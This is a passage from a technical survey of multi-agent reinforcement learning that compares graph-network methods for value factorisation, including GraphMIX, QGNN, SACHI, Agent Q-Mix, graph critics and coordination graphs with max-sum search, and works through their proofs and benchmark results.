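The weights used to compute the shares may be negative, and Naderializadeh and colleagues argue that this takes the network beyond monotone functions. Negative weights change the targets from which the agents learn, but Q_tot stays monotone. The shares are also a crude form of credit because they are always positive, so an agent that reduced the team's reward still gets a positive amount whenever the total is positive.

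If every attention weight w_ij is 1/n, all nodes compute the same average, so they get the same vector and the same share. The mixer then reduces to VDN with a learned function applied to the sum of the values. When Naderializadeh and colleagues tried equal weights on three maps, performance fell less than it did with the wrong choice about the local loss, and on one map it rose slightly. The local loss probably helps mainly by giving each agent a more direct training signal, and less by assigning credit among them.

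Naderializadeh and colleagues tested GraphMIX on nine SMAC maps that the benchmark classes as hard or super hard, with five runs per map. Its median win rate was well above QMIX's on four maps and above weighted QMIX's on five. They chose for each map whether to use the local loss, and QMIX has no equivalent setting to adjust. But this choice cannot explain the whole advantage, because two of the four wins over QMIX came with the local loss switched off.

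### QGNN: a graph network inside the agents

Kortvelesy and Prorok (2022), in *QGNN*, moved the graph network from the mixer into the agents. Their method computes and trains the values in six steps:

1. Each agent encodes its history with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that updates a memory vector after every observation. The result is the agent's starting vector x_i^(0), with 64 numbers.
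2. Two rounds of message passing produce x_i^(1) and x_i^(2).
3. Another network reads x_i^(0) and x_i^(2) side by side and outputs one value q_i for each action.
4. Each agent chooses its action by ε-greedy exploration, with ε falling from 1 to 0.05 over the first 100,000 steps of training.
5. During training, a mixer combines the values of the chosen actions into Q_tot.
6. Gradient descent reduces the error of Q_tot and adjusts the mixer, the message functions and the history encoders together.

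The message passing in step 2 uses EdgeConv, in which a message depends on the receiver's vector and on how the sender's vector differs from it:

$$x_i^{(l+1)}=\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}} f_{\text{edge}}\big(x_i^{(l)},\;x_j^{(l)}-x_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The three traffic lights in a line again have 4, 1 and 2 waiting cars. If f_edge(x, d) = x + d, each message is the sender's number, and a round is the plain sum used in the first section. If f_edge(x, d) = max(0, d), the middle light gets 3 + 1 = 4, the total by which its neighbours' queues exceed its own, and the outer lights get 0. Training can produce either function or many others.

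With two rounds, q_i depends on histories up to two links away, so agent 2 can name the coin if it is within two links of agent 1. However, the agents have to exchange vectors twice before every action. Kortvelesy and Prorok note that this is not a problem when the whole team runs on one computer, and that they did not address the delays and lost messages that real robots would face.

The mixer in step 5 has the form

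$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\phi_{\text{outer}}\Big(\bigoplus_i \phi_{\text{inner}}(q_i)\Big)$$

The same network φ_inner processes every agent's value, ⊕ combines the results regardless of order, and φ_outer turns the combination into one number. In practice ⊕ is a power mean, which can come close to a minimum, an average or a maximum depending on its exponent. Kortvelesy and Prorok take this form from Deep Sets, an architecture for unordered collections, and justify it by noting that Deep Sets can approximate any function that ignores the order of its inputs.

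QGNN does not have that universality. To ensure IGM, both networks have only positive weights, which makes the mixer monotone. It therefore cannot represent, for example, the gap between the highest and lowest q_i, which does not depend on the agents' order but shrinks when the lowest value rises. The mixer is also more restricted than QMIX's in two ways. It has to treat all agents alike, so it cannot express a rule such as 5q_1 + q_2/5, and it does not take the state as input, so any difference between agents or situations has to come from the q_i themselves.

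Step 6 uses the temporal-difference loss, the squared error in the Bellman equation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{tot}}(h',a';\theta^-)-Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here θ stands for all the weights and θ⁻ for an older copy, refreshed every 200 steps so that the target does not change with each update. As in VDN and QMIX, the maximum uses each agent's highest value at the next step.

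### The case for a simple mixer

Most work after VDN made the mixer more elaborate. Kortvelesy and Prorok argue that the effort belongs in the agents' networks. Their main reason, which the coin game illustrates, is that if an agent's best action depends on something it has not observed, its own correct value looks like noise to it. No mixer can correct the agent's estimates, because the mixer only combines numbers that the agents have already computed.

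Kortvelesy and Prorok also argue from the Shapley value. The agents' Shapley values always sum to the team's result, so the mixer only has to add them. But computing any one of them requires knowing what every subset of the team would achieve. They conclude that a simple mixer is enough when each agent's value is computed with enough information about the whole team.

The Shapley argument proves less than the coin game does. Any single total can be split into shares that add up to it, and equal shares would work as well as Shapley's. Factorisation is harder because the same lists of values have to fit every joint action the team might choose. Messages about histories do not tell an agent what its teammates are about to do at the same moment. Kortvelesy and Prorok discuss this using the matching game, which the next section returns to.

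### StarCraft, coalitions and component swaps

Kortvelesy and Prorok chose the SMAC map 1o_10b_vs_1r for their 2022 StarCraft test because it is difficult and seemed to need more coordination than other maps. In it, an overseer (a flying scout) and ten banelings (units that attack by exploding) face a single enemy. On three easier maps, every method they tried won reliably.

The experiments compared QGNN with VDN, a carefully tuned QMIX, GraphMIX and QMIX-Att. QMIX-Att, which comes from earlier work on REFIL, keeps QMIX's mixer but lets each agent's value network attend to all the other agents in a single layer, so it too needs messages while the agents act. Each method had at least ten runs, and its score is the average win rate over those runs at the best point in training.

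| Method | Messages while acting | Best win rate in StarCraft | Best reward in coalition task |
|---|---|---|---|
| QGNN | Yes | 0.98 | 4.21 |
| QMIX-Att | Yes | 0.96 | 4.06 |
| VDN, QMIX and GraphMIX | No | 0.49 | 3.53 |

The methods with messages won about twice as often as those without. QGNN and QMIX-Att differ by only 0.02, so on this map having the teammates' information mattered far more than how the network processed it. GraphMIX contains a graph network but still fell in the lower group, which is what one would expect if the information has to reach the agents before they act. When Kortvelesy and Prorok shortened the communication range, QGNN's results moved closer to QMIX's; a later section covers that test.

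In the coalition task, 16 agents each join one of 4 tasks. Each agent's score for each task is drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 2. A coalition is worth the average score of its members, and an empty one is worth −10. All agents can exchange messages with each other. An agent that scores low on every task does the least harm in a large coalition, where it hardly changes the average, but it can find the right coalition only if it knows something about the others' scores.

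Kortvelesy and Prorok define the team reward as the sum of the four coalitions' values. Agents that chose tasks at random would then earn about 7.5, far more than the best method in the table. The published scores make sense if they are instead averages over the four tasks, in which case random choice earns about 1.9 and agents that each choose their best task earn about 3.4. This agrees with their explanation of the 3.53, that the methods without messages did as well as agents can by looking only at their own scores. Messages raised the result by about a fifth.

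The QGNN paper tests hybrids of QGNN and QMIX to find out which component was responsible for QGNN's performance. Replacing the value network in QMIX or QMIX-Att with QGNN's clearly improved performance, while exchanging the two mixers made very little difference. For eight agents, QGNN's mixer has 193 parameters and QMIX's has 20,481, so the small mixer performed almost as well with about a hundredth of the parameters. In the coalition task, QGNN's value network scored slightly higher with QMIX's mixer (4.33) than with its own (4.21).

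Replacing QMIX's value network with QGNN's adds both messages and a more complex network. Comparing QGNN with QMIX-Att separates these effects better, since both value networks receive information from the whole team and both can use QMIX's mixer. In the coalition task, replacing QMIX-Att's value network with QGNN's raised the reward from 4.06 to 4.33. A deeper network for processing messages therefore helps somewhat, though less than having messages at all. Kortvelesy and Prorok found a larger gap in the Estimate Game, a task they designed so that the right answer depends on neighbours' observations.

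### Comparisons since 2022

*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) builds a method with nearly the same structure as QGNN and compares it with twelve others, but not with QGNN or GraphMIX. The method passes messages between all agents for two rounds, computes one value per action for each agent and combines the chosen values with QMIX's mixer. As in a transformer, each receiver forms a query and each sender a key, both learned from the agents' vectors. The match between query and key sets the weight of the message, so the same sender can have more influence on some teammates than on others.

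They ran five small tasks with five runs each:

- In Reference, each of two agents sees only the other's destination.
- In Speaker-Listener, one agent sees the destination and the other has to go there.
- In Crypto, an agent sends its partner a message that an eavesdropper should not understand.
- In Adversary, the team hides its target from an opponent by spreading out.
- In Disperse, the agents have to occupy one zone each.

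DGN, another method in the comparison, also uses a graph network inside the agents but weights all neighbours equally.

| Final reward (higher is better) | SACHI | DGN | QMIX | QPLEX | QTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −25.4 | −42.0 | −28.8 | −65.7 | −39.3 |
| Speaker-Listener | −17.2 | −17.8 | −18.5 | −29.5 | −34.3 |
| Crypto | 48.0 | 48.0 | −14.3 | 9.0 | 46.1 |
| Adversary | 85.0 | 83.5 | 10.5 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
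| Disperse | −0.37 | −0.39 | −2.57 | −2.99 | −4.55 |

SACHI beat QMIX on every task with the same mixer, which supports Kortvelesy and Prorok's view that the agents' networks are the better place for added complexity. But the gaps don't only reflect the benefit of messages. On Crypto, VDN scored 47.7 without any messages, so QMIX's poor result there comes from QMIX itself, not from a lack of information. On Adversary, QTRAN came close to SACHI, also without sending messages while acting. Changing the factorisation therefore closed most of the gap between QMIX and SACHI on that task, although Gupta and colleagues take QTRAN's remaining shortfall as a sign that richer factorisations are not enough. On Reference and Disperse, the richer factorisations did worse than QMIX, so they don't reliably substitute for messages.

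Gupta and colleagues state that SACHI needs no explicit communication when the agents act. But under their formulas, agents on separate machines would have to communicate, because each agent's values include a weighted sum over its teammates' current encodings. In Speaker-Listener, the listener's network in effect receives what the speaker sees. QMIX's agents have to learn a signal to convey that information, and they did almost as well as SACHI in that task.

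Both of the earlier papers used the original SMAC battles rather than the improved *SMACv2* (2022). *COGNAC* (2025) offers a different kind of challenge, a collection of tasks in which the agents form networks such as those of power grids, traffic lights or computers. IPPO, in which every agent trains its own policy and critic independently, gave the best results. Standard methods with centralised training, which share information between agents during training, learned more slowly, were less stable and had trouble with larger networks. *COGNAC* suggests that these methods need extra information or communication between agents, which would favour designs like QGNN. But IPPO did best without either, so the result is also evidence that a known network structure does not by itself make centralised training worthwhile.

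### Scoring who should talk to whom

In the methods so far, agents exchange messages to choose an action in the world. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, apply the same machinery to the choice of whom to communicate with. Their agents are large language models that solve a problem together in two or three rounds. In each round, every agent picks one of six options:

- work alone;
- send its work to everyone;
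- send a question to one other agent;
- collect the work of everyone else;
- pass its work to the next agent for checking;
- debate with one partner.

The choices of all the agents together determine the communication graph for that round.

A separate small network makes these choices. It runs two rounds of message passing over the current communication graph, which has no links at the start. A gated recurrent unit carries information from one round of discussion to the next, and a final layer outputs six values per agent. QMIX's mixer combines the values of the chosen options into an estimate of the team reward, which is

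$$R=w_{\text{acc}}\cdot\text{accuracy}-w_{\text{tok}}\cdot\min\Big(\frac{\text{tokens used}}{10{,}000},\,1\Big)$$

Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write. Jiang and colleagues set the weights to 1.25 and 0.10 for one of the two models they tested, so a correct answer earns 1.20 if it took 5,000 tokens and 1.15 if it took 10,000 or more. Accuracy matters most, and saving tokens matters mainly when choosing among ways of getting the answer right.

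This reward can easily produce a joint value that no monotone mixer fits. Suppose two agents know the same fact and a third needs it. If neither sends it, the answer is wrong and the team gets about 0. If one sends it, the team gets 1.20, and if both do, it gets 1.15 because the second message wastes tokens. Each agent does better by sending the fact only if the other doesn't, so neither has a fixed ranking of its options. Jiang and colleagues' proof that training converges to the true joint value assumes that QMIX's mixer can represent that value, so it doesn't cover such cases.

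In practice the system did well after very little training, with 15 example problems for each of three domains. It used teams of three agents and a fourth model that wrote the final answer. On seven benchmarks in coding, reasoning and mathematics, Jiang and colleagues obtained these average accuracies:

| Underlying model | One model alone | Best competing system | Agent Q-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
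| GPT-OSS:120B | 48.7% | 68.6% (AutoGen) | 72.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 52.7% | 64.9% (Microsoft Agent Framework) | 66.9% |

Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a set of reasoning questions, while most of the other multi-agent systems used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. The trained network mostly sent work to every agent on mathematics problems and often let the agents work alone on coding problems that the model could already solve. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent in three with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9 percentage points, against 10 for AutoGen. The test had 70 questions, so these drops amount to two more wrong answers for Agent Q-Mix and seven for AutoGen.

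We cannot tell from these numbers how much the graph network contributes, because Jiang and colleagues did not test the system without message passing or with a simpler mixer. They did vary the number of agents, the amount of training data, the reward weights and the number of rounds. With three agents, a network that takes all their inputs as one list might do as well.

### Graph networks as critics

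The agents' policies, rather than the critic, choose actions. Nobody has to find the joint action that maximises the critic's output, so the critic does not need to satisfy IGM or use a monotone mixer. A critic that receives all the agents' actions can represent the matching game exactly. It can also output one number for the whole team without computing per-agent values.

Graph critics are most useful when the team changes. In *PLATO*, Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026) studied a simulation of wildfires on a grid. Firefighters stand at fixed positions and choose which fire within range to fight. New fires break out or spread, and a firefighter who runs out of suppressant has to leave and refill. Putting out a fire of size s earns a reward of 2^s, and letting it burn out incurs a penalty of 2^s. An ordinary network takes an input of fixed length, which would have to be padded to fit the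 largest number of fires and firefighters that might occur.

PLATO's critic has one node per firefighter and one per fire, with edges between firefighters and the fires they can fight. In the first round of message passing, connected firefighters and fires exchange information. In the second, a firefighter also receives information about the others who could fight the same fires. The critic then adds each node's starting vector to its final one, averages over all nodes and turns the result into a single estimate of V. Averaging removes information about the number of nodes, so two identical groups of firefighters with separate but identical fires get the same estimate as one group, although together they can earn twice as much.

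The policy uses no graph network. It summarises the visible firefighters by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of their features. It then compares this summary with a description of each current fire and gives each fire a probability, so a new fire adds one more option.

On a 4 × 4 grid where the team stayed the same and fires did not spread, PLATO and two of the three learning methods it was compared with earned 12.0, and the third earned 11.8. With new fires, spreading and departures switched on, PLATO earned 149, the best of the other learning methods earned 74, and a simple rule of always fighting the strongest fire earned 81. Policies trained on one grid did not always work well on another. With the same changes switched on, a policy from the 2 × 3 grid earned only 5 on the 3 × 3 grid, where DGN earned 27, but policies from the 3 × 3 grid did better than the competitors on a 5 ×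 5 grid. Saleh Abadi and colleagues varied only the policy's design in their main component tests, so it is unknown how much of PLATO's advantage comes from the graph critic.

A team can also use a graph network in the agents but not in the critic. In *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2026) let drones and ground robots exchange messages with others in radio range through a graph attention network. Their critic, which has the Deep Sets form, encodes each robot's observation separately, averages the results and computes V from the average. Because its inputs are observations rather than per-agent values, its weights do not have to be positive, unlike those in QGNN's mixer.

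*Dual-Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Handover Optimization* (Salvatori, Vannella and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a critic should factorise the joint value. Its agents control when a mobile network hands a phone over from one antenna's area, or cell, to the next. Each pair of neighbouring cells has an offset that makes handovers between them easier or harder. Every offset is an agent with seven settings from −6 to 6 decibels, and the team reward is the total data the network delivers per second. Two agents are neighbours in the graph if their pairs share a cell. A graph network computes each agent's policy from measurements at nearby cells.

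Salvatori and colleagues compared three central critics in a simulated network with 8 cells and 8 offsets. One predicted the joint value directly from all measurements and actions, one used QMIX's monotone mixer, and one used a mixer without the monotonicity constraint. Both factorised critics did worse than the direct one, which the researchers attribute to the high variance of their learning. Because the policies choose the actions, factorising the critic restricts the values it can represent and brings little benefit.

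A single central critic became a problem in a larger simulation, based on an operator's network in the centre of Manchester. The simulation has 30 cells, 300 users and 64 offsets, which allow about 10^54 joint actions. It is hard to work out from one number for the whole network which of the 64 settings made a difference. Salvatori and colleagues divided the area into four overlapping regions and gave each its own graph critic, which predicts only that region's data rate from the measurements and offsets inside it. With these regional critics, the policies learned faster and performed better than with one critic for the whole network. They also beat a version in which a central critic predicted a separate result for each antenna site.

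The improvement comes from more local rewards as well as from the graph network. Each regional critic learns from its own region's data rate instead of the team total, and Bagnell and Ng's results predict that local rewards make learning faster. This requires measuring each region's rate separately, which a team that receives only one shared reward cannot do.

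## Knowing what others observe and knowing what they do

The argument for putting a graph network inside the agents is that messages let per-agent values represent a joint value even when the agents depend on one another. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only agent 1 sees a coin flip that comes up 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if both agents choose the number that came up, and 0 otherwise. After one message from agent 1 giving the result, both agents can value that number at 1 and the other at 0, and the monotone mixer min(q_1, q_2) gives the right payoff for every joint action.

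If the team instead earns 1 whenever the two choices match, as in the matching game, a message about the coin does not improve the fit. The payoff of each choice depends on what the other agent is choosing at that moment, which is not yet in either agent's history.

### QGNN's argument from the matching game

Kortvelesy and Prorok nevertheless use the matching game to argue for messages. Their argument has three steps:

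1. If agent 2 plays 0, agent 1 lowers the payoff by switching from 0 to 1. If agent 2 plays 1, the same switch raises it.
2. If q_1 depends only on agent 1's action, the switch changes q_1 by the same amount in both cases, so the payoff cannot be a monotone function of q_1.
3. With non-local information, the change in q_1 can depend on agent 2's action, and a monotone mixer can then fit.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 holds only if q_1 receives the action that agent 2 is taking now. QGNN's messages carry encoded histories, which include past actions but not current ones. Kortvelesy and Prorok list as a limitation that an agent has to infer its teammates' actions from their states. They consider this easy when all agents follow the same deterministic policy, and impossible when policies are random.

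They also state that no values based on local information can satisfy IGM in such games. The matching game is a counterexample, since both agents can value 0 more highly than 1. Fitting the joint value exactly is a different goal from choosing a good joint action, and shared histories help much more with choosing the action.

### Shared histories are enough for a good choice

Suppose every agent's network receives the joint history h. For each h, let a*(h) be one best joint action, selected by a rule that all agents share, such as taking the first one in a fixed list. Write a*_{-i}(h) for the other agents' part of it, and define

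$$q_i(h,u_i)=Q\big(h,\,u_i,\,a^*_{-i}(h)\big)$$

This is the joint value if agent i plays u_i and every other agent plays its part of a*. No joint action is better than a*, so no u_i gives agent i a higher value than its part of a*. If every agent takes its highest-valued action, the team plays a*, and IGM holds.

Ties between actions can lead the agents to a bad joint choice. Suppose the team earns a reward of 1 unless both agents choose action 1, and a* is (0, 0). Each agent then values both of its actions at 1, because either earns 1 while the other agent plays 0. If both break the tie by choosing action 1, the team earns nothing. The agents therefore have to break ties in favour of a*, or the network has to subtract a small amount from the value of every other action.

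Agents that follow a common rule can coordinate even in some cases where each seems to need to know the others' actions. Gupta and colleagues motivate SACHI with two delivery drones approaching the same rooftop, where the right action for each depends on what the other does. SACHI's messages contain only observations and the agents' identities, but this can be enough. If both drones know both positions and follow the same rule, each can work out that drone 1 lands first.

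The proof shows that suitable values exist, but it relies on strong assumptions. Every agent needs information about the whole team, and the network must distinguish agents that have to act differently, even if they look identical. The network must also approximate a function whose definition includes a search over all joint actions. Training may not find that function even if the network can represent it.

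Kortvelesy and Prorok remark that, with enough capacity, each agent could predict the global value, and that this would be a valid factorisation. The formula above makes their remark precise. Agent i can predict the joint value for one assumed choice by its teammates, which is enough for it to choose an action, but not for every choice they might make.

### The full table stays out of reach

For a fixed joint history h, every message is also fixed, regardless of how many rounds the network runs or how large its vectors are. Each q_i(h, u_i) can therefore vary only with agent i's own action, and no monotone mixer of such functions fits the matching game.

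The same reasoning applies to any joint value. A monotone function can fit the value exactly at a history h only if each agent has a ranking of its actions that holds whatever the others do at the same time. Messages let that ranking change between histories, but not between joint actions within the same history. The condition for a sum is stricter. With two agents and two actions each, the mixed difference must be zero at every h.

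In a game with one state and no observations, there is nothing to communicate, so a graph network in the agents can produce exactly the same lists of values as separate networks. In the three-action game, the best sum therefore fits as badly as before, and the agents still avoid the best joint action.

Q-learning doesn't always need accurate values for every joint action. Its target uses only the value of the best next joint action, so errors in the other values do no harm as long as that value is right. But training fits the estimates to all the joint actions the agents try, and errors on poor joint actions can cause a worse action to be ranked above the best one.

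### Payoffs for pairs of actions

A coordination graph adds terms that depend on two agents' actions together:

$$Q(h,a)\approx\sum_i q_i(h_i,a_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in E}q_{ij}(h_i,h_j,a_i,a_j)$$

E is the set of edges. With two agents and one edge, q_12 can equal Q, so the matching game and the three-action game both have an exact fit. For ten agents with five actions each, even a graph with all 45 pairs needs 45 × 25 + 50 = 1,175 numbers per joint history, while a full table needs 9,765,625.

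*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to work by Guestrin and colleagues and describes its modern version, deep coordination graphs (DCG). In DCG, neural networks estimate the pair payoffs, and message passing finds a joint action with a high total. Q-learning can then train the whole estimate. Pairs share network weights, so experience with one pair improves the estimates for others.

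Two agents that share no reward term may still need an edge between them, like the traffic lights at either end of a nearly full road. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives conditions under which edges between agents that share a reward term are enough. Each agent's next state must depend only on its own state and action, and its policy only on its own state. The future reward of a pair then depends on that pair alone, and the joint value is a sum over pairs.

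Their method satisfies the second condition only approximately, because coordinating through the graph makes an agent's action depend on its neighbours' states. It also trains each pair as if the two agents could choose whatever is best for that pair. If ten agents are all connected to each other, each belongs to nine pairs but can take only one action, so the sum over pairs can be too high. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues include such discrepancies in an error bound.

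### Max-sum on a chain of three agents

Once the values contain pair payoffs, agents can no longer choose well by looking only at their own q_i. Max-sum, also called max-plus, finds a joint action by passing messages of the form

$$m_{j\to i}(a_i)=\max_{a_j}\Big[q_j(a_j)+q_{ij}(a_i,a_j)+\sum_{k\in N(j)\setminus\{i\}}m_{k\to j}(a_j)\Big]$$

For each action that agent i might take, agent j sends agent i the highest total that j and the agents behind it can reach. Agent i adds all the incoming messages to its q_i and takes the action with the highest sum.

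Suppose three agents stand in a chain and each chooses 0 or 1. A pair of neighbours earns 1 if both choose 0, 0.6 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Agent 3 earns a bonus of 1 for choosing 1.

| | For action 0 | For action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Message from agent 1 to agent 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Message from agent 3 to agent 2 | 1 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
| Agent 2's sum | 2 | 2.2 |
| Message from agent 2 to agent 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
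| Message from agent 2 to agent 3, plus the bonus | 2 | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 |

All three agents choose action 1, and the team earns 2.2. Without the bonus, the sums would be 2 for action 0 and 1.2 for action 1, so all three would choose action 0. Agent 3's bonus therefore changes agent 1's choice, although the two are not neighbours.

On a graph without loops, each final sum that max-sum computes is exactly the best total the team can achieve if the agent takes that action and everyone else responds as well as possible. If there is only one best joint action, these totals are per-agent values that satisfy IGM, so max-sum computes at every step what a graph network with shared histories would have to learn to output.

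A max-sum message contains one number for each of the receiver's actions, whereas a graph network's message is a learned vector that summarises histories and need not refer to any action. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* replaces the max-sum search with learned messages. Its method, DICG, learns from the agents' observations how much weight each agent should give to each teammate, and a graph network then computes values or actions directly. Choosing actions this way takes less computation, but DICG does not explicitly compare joint actions.

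Max-sum has to run again every time the agents act. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) considers this impractical for most applications with limited computing power and bandwidth, so it learns graphs with fewer edges.

### Why agents cannot skip the search

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, argue that better value estimates do not remove the need for coordination while acting. Their Theorem 3.2 states that a factorised model can represent a joint value exactly while agents that each maximise their own utility still miss the best joint action. The proof promises an example that is a sum of per-agent utilities, but the example it gives also needs a pair payoff:

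| Joint action | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Pair payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Agents that look only at their own utilities both choose 1 and earn 2 instead of 3. This could not happen without the pair payoff, because the maximum of a sum of separate functions is the sum of their maxima, so separate choices are always best when the joint value is purely additive. The theorem applies to coordination graphs whose agents ignore the edges, so it does not cover DCG, whose agents use them. It also does not show that independent agents cannot play (0, 0), since they would do so if both valued 0 more than 1.

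### Three-way dependence and the cost of exact search

Pair payoffs have a limit of their own, which Gupta and colleagues prove in their Theorem B.1. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if an even number of them choose 1. The proof uses the three-way difference, which adds the payoffs of joint actions with an even number of 1s and subtracts the others:

$$\Delta=\sum_{a_1,a_2,a_3}(-1)^{a_1+a_2+a_3}\,Q(a_1,a_2,a_3)$$

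A term that depends on only two agents takes the same value whether the third plays 0 or 1. That value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every sum of single-agent and pair terms therefore has Δ = 0. In the parity game, the four joint actions worth 1 all have a plus sign, so Δ = 4. The published proof gets −2 because of a sign error, but any non-zero value shows that the game can't be written as such a sum.

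Under uniform sampling, the best pairwise fit estimates 0.5 for all eight joint actions, so the agents can't use it to choose between them. The game is still easy, since the agents can all choose 0. A three-way term with eight entries would fit exactly, but parity among n agents needs a term that covers all n.

Adding more edges or larger terms also makes the search harder. Variable elimination, the exact method, removes agents one at a time. Before removing an agent, it records that agent's best response to every combination of actions by its remaining neighbours, which links those neighbours to each other. The graph's treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when it is removed, using the best order of removal. It is 1 for a chain, 2 for a ring and n − 1 if every pair has an edge.

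The computation needed to find the best joint action exactly grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth. With five actions per agent, a step on a chain compares at most 25 combinations, whereas ten fully linked agents require comparing all 9,765,625. On graphs with loops, max-sum is faster but only approximate. Max-sum also requires the joint value to be a sum of terms, as *Non-Linear Coordination Graphs* (2022) points out, so combining the payoffs more flexibly requires a different search method.

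### An early test on one-shot games

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared sums of per-agent, pair and three-agent terms in games that last one step. Each game had six agents. In five of the games the agents observed nothing, so messages about observations would have made no difference. The networks learned from 100,000 joint actions chosen uniformly at random, and each experiment had ten runs. These five games tested different coordination problems:

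- In Dispersion, the agents should split evenly between two actions.
- In Platonia, the team earns 6 only if exactly one agent sends a telegram.
- In Climb, a risky action pays 6 if everyone takes it and nothing if only some do, while safe actions pay 3.
- In Penalty, two actions pay 6 if all agents agree on one of them, and mixing them costs 6.
- In Aloha, radio stations on six islands should broadcast without interfering with their neighbours.

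The next table shows how much reward the team lost, on average, by taking the joint action with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

| Game | Per-agent terms | All pairs | All groups of three | One output per joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Platonia | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Aloha | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

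Pair terms solved three of the five games, and per-agent terms solved none. In a sixth game, in which each firefighter sees only two of seven houses, per-agent terms found 700 of the 779 best joint actions and pair terms found all of them. The full table, with one output per joint action, did poorly on Climb because 100,000 samples were too few for its 729 outputs.

Larger terms did not always lead to better choices. Any sum of pair terms can also be written as a sum of three-agent terms, so the three-agent class contains the pairwise fit that solved Climb. The three-agent version had a lower mean squared error than the pairwise one, 0.17 against 0.25, but it badly underestimated the one joint action that mattered.

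Pairwise terms can represent the best joint action in Platonia, although Castellini and colleagues conclude that no scalable method of the time could handle such games. If each sender adds 1 and each pair of senders subtracts 2, the totals for zero, one, two and three senders are 0, 1, 0 and −3, so exactly one sender is best. Training does not find these terms because others fit the payoffs better. Under uniform sampling, the best pairwise fit gives an estimate of about 5.6 when nobody sends a telegram, where the true payoff is 0, and only 3 when exactly one agent does.

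### Combining both kinds of message

A team may need both to share observations and to compare joint actions. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. In its method, DMCG, a graph network first mixes the agents' observations. DCG's pair payoff functions then take the resulting vectors as input, and max-sum-style message passing selects the actions.

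They compared it with DCG and DICG on four tasks, with four runs per method. In Gather, five agents have to meet at one of three places, and only those that start nearby know which is best. In Disperse, twelve agents have to staff the hospital that currently needs them. In Pursuit, ten predators hunt prey. Catching prey takes two predators acting at the same moment, and failed attempts reduce the reward. In Hallway, groups of agents have to reach a goal at the same time without getting in each other's way.

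| Method | Graph network over observations | Pair payoffs | Gather | Disperse | Pursuit | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICG | Yes | No | 97% | −0.4 | 0.0 | 82% |
| DCG | No | Yes | 78% | −2.0 | 4.4 | 98% |
| DMCG | Yes | Yes | 98% | −1.4 | 4.6 | 99% |

The difference is clearest on Pursuit. DICG, which shares observations, caught nothing, while DCG did almost as well as DMCG. Two other methods with pair payoffs scored 3.5 and 3. On Gather, where the agents need to learn which place is best, DICG did much better than DCG and nearly as well as DMCG. DICG was also the best of the three on Disperse, so pair payoffs do not always improve results.

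The combination takes longer to train. DMCG trained for 24 hours on Pursuit, compared with 12 for DCG and 8 for DICG. On Gather, DMCG reached its best result in 180,000 episodes, compared with 800,000 for DICG, but it took 9 hours to do so while DICG took 2.5. Making DCG's payoff networks wider or giving DICG more layers did not enable either to match DMCG on Gather, so DMCG's advantage there does not come from size alone.

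It is less clear which part of DMCG's graph network helps. The method learns weighted mixtures of several base graphs and multiplies them together, but all the base graphs start with an edge between every pair of nodes. A weighted average of identical graphs is the same graph, so the mixtures can differ only if training also changes the base graphs. When Gupta and colleagues started from sparse graphs instead, results on Gather were worse, and increasing the max-sum rounds from 8 to 16 did not help.

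### Letting agents see actions already chosen

Agents can also choose one after another, so that later agents know what earlier ones have decided. In the matching game, agent 2 can then assign a value of 1 to the action that matches agent 1's choice and 0 to the other. If q_1 is always 0, q_1 + q_2 equals the joint value exactly. Step 3 of QGNN's argument holds here because q_2 depends on agent 1's current action.

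*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) examines how many earlier choices each agent needs to see. Its example is a chain of three agents in which all choosing 0 earns 2 and all choosing 1 earns 1.2, like the chain above without the bonus. If everyone currently chooses 1, no agent gains by switching alone. But if agent 2 copies agent 1 and agent 3 copies agent 2, agent 1 can switch to 0 and the others will too, so the team earns 2.

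The order in which the agents choose matters. Suppose the middle agent goes last and sees both of the others, who do not see each other. It can then remain stable for all three agents to choose 1, because when one end agent switches to 0, the other stays at 1. Their main theorem rules this out by requiring each agent to see the choice of every earlier agent that shares a coordination edge with it or with any later agent. If no agent can then improve its response to the choices it sees, the policy is optimal for the whole team. The theorem assumes that all agents see the full state and that the coordination graph represents the joint value exactly. Finding the order that requires the fewest links is as hard as finding the best order for variable elimination.

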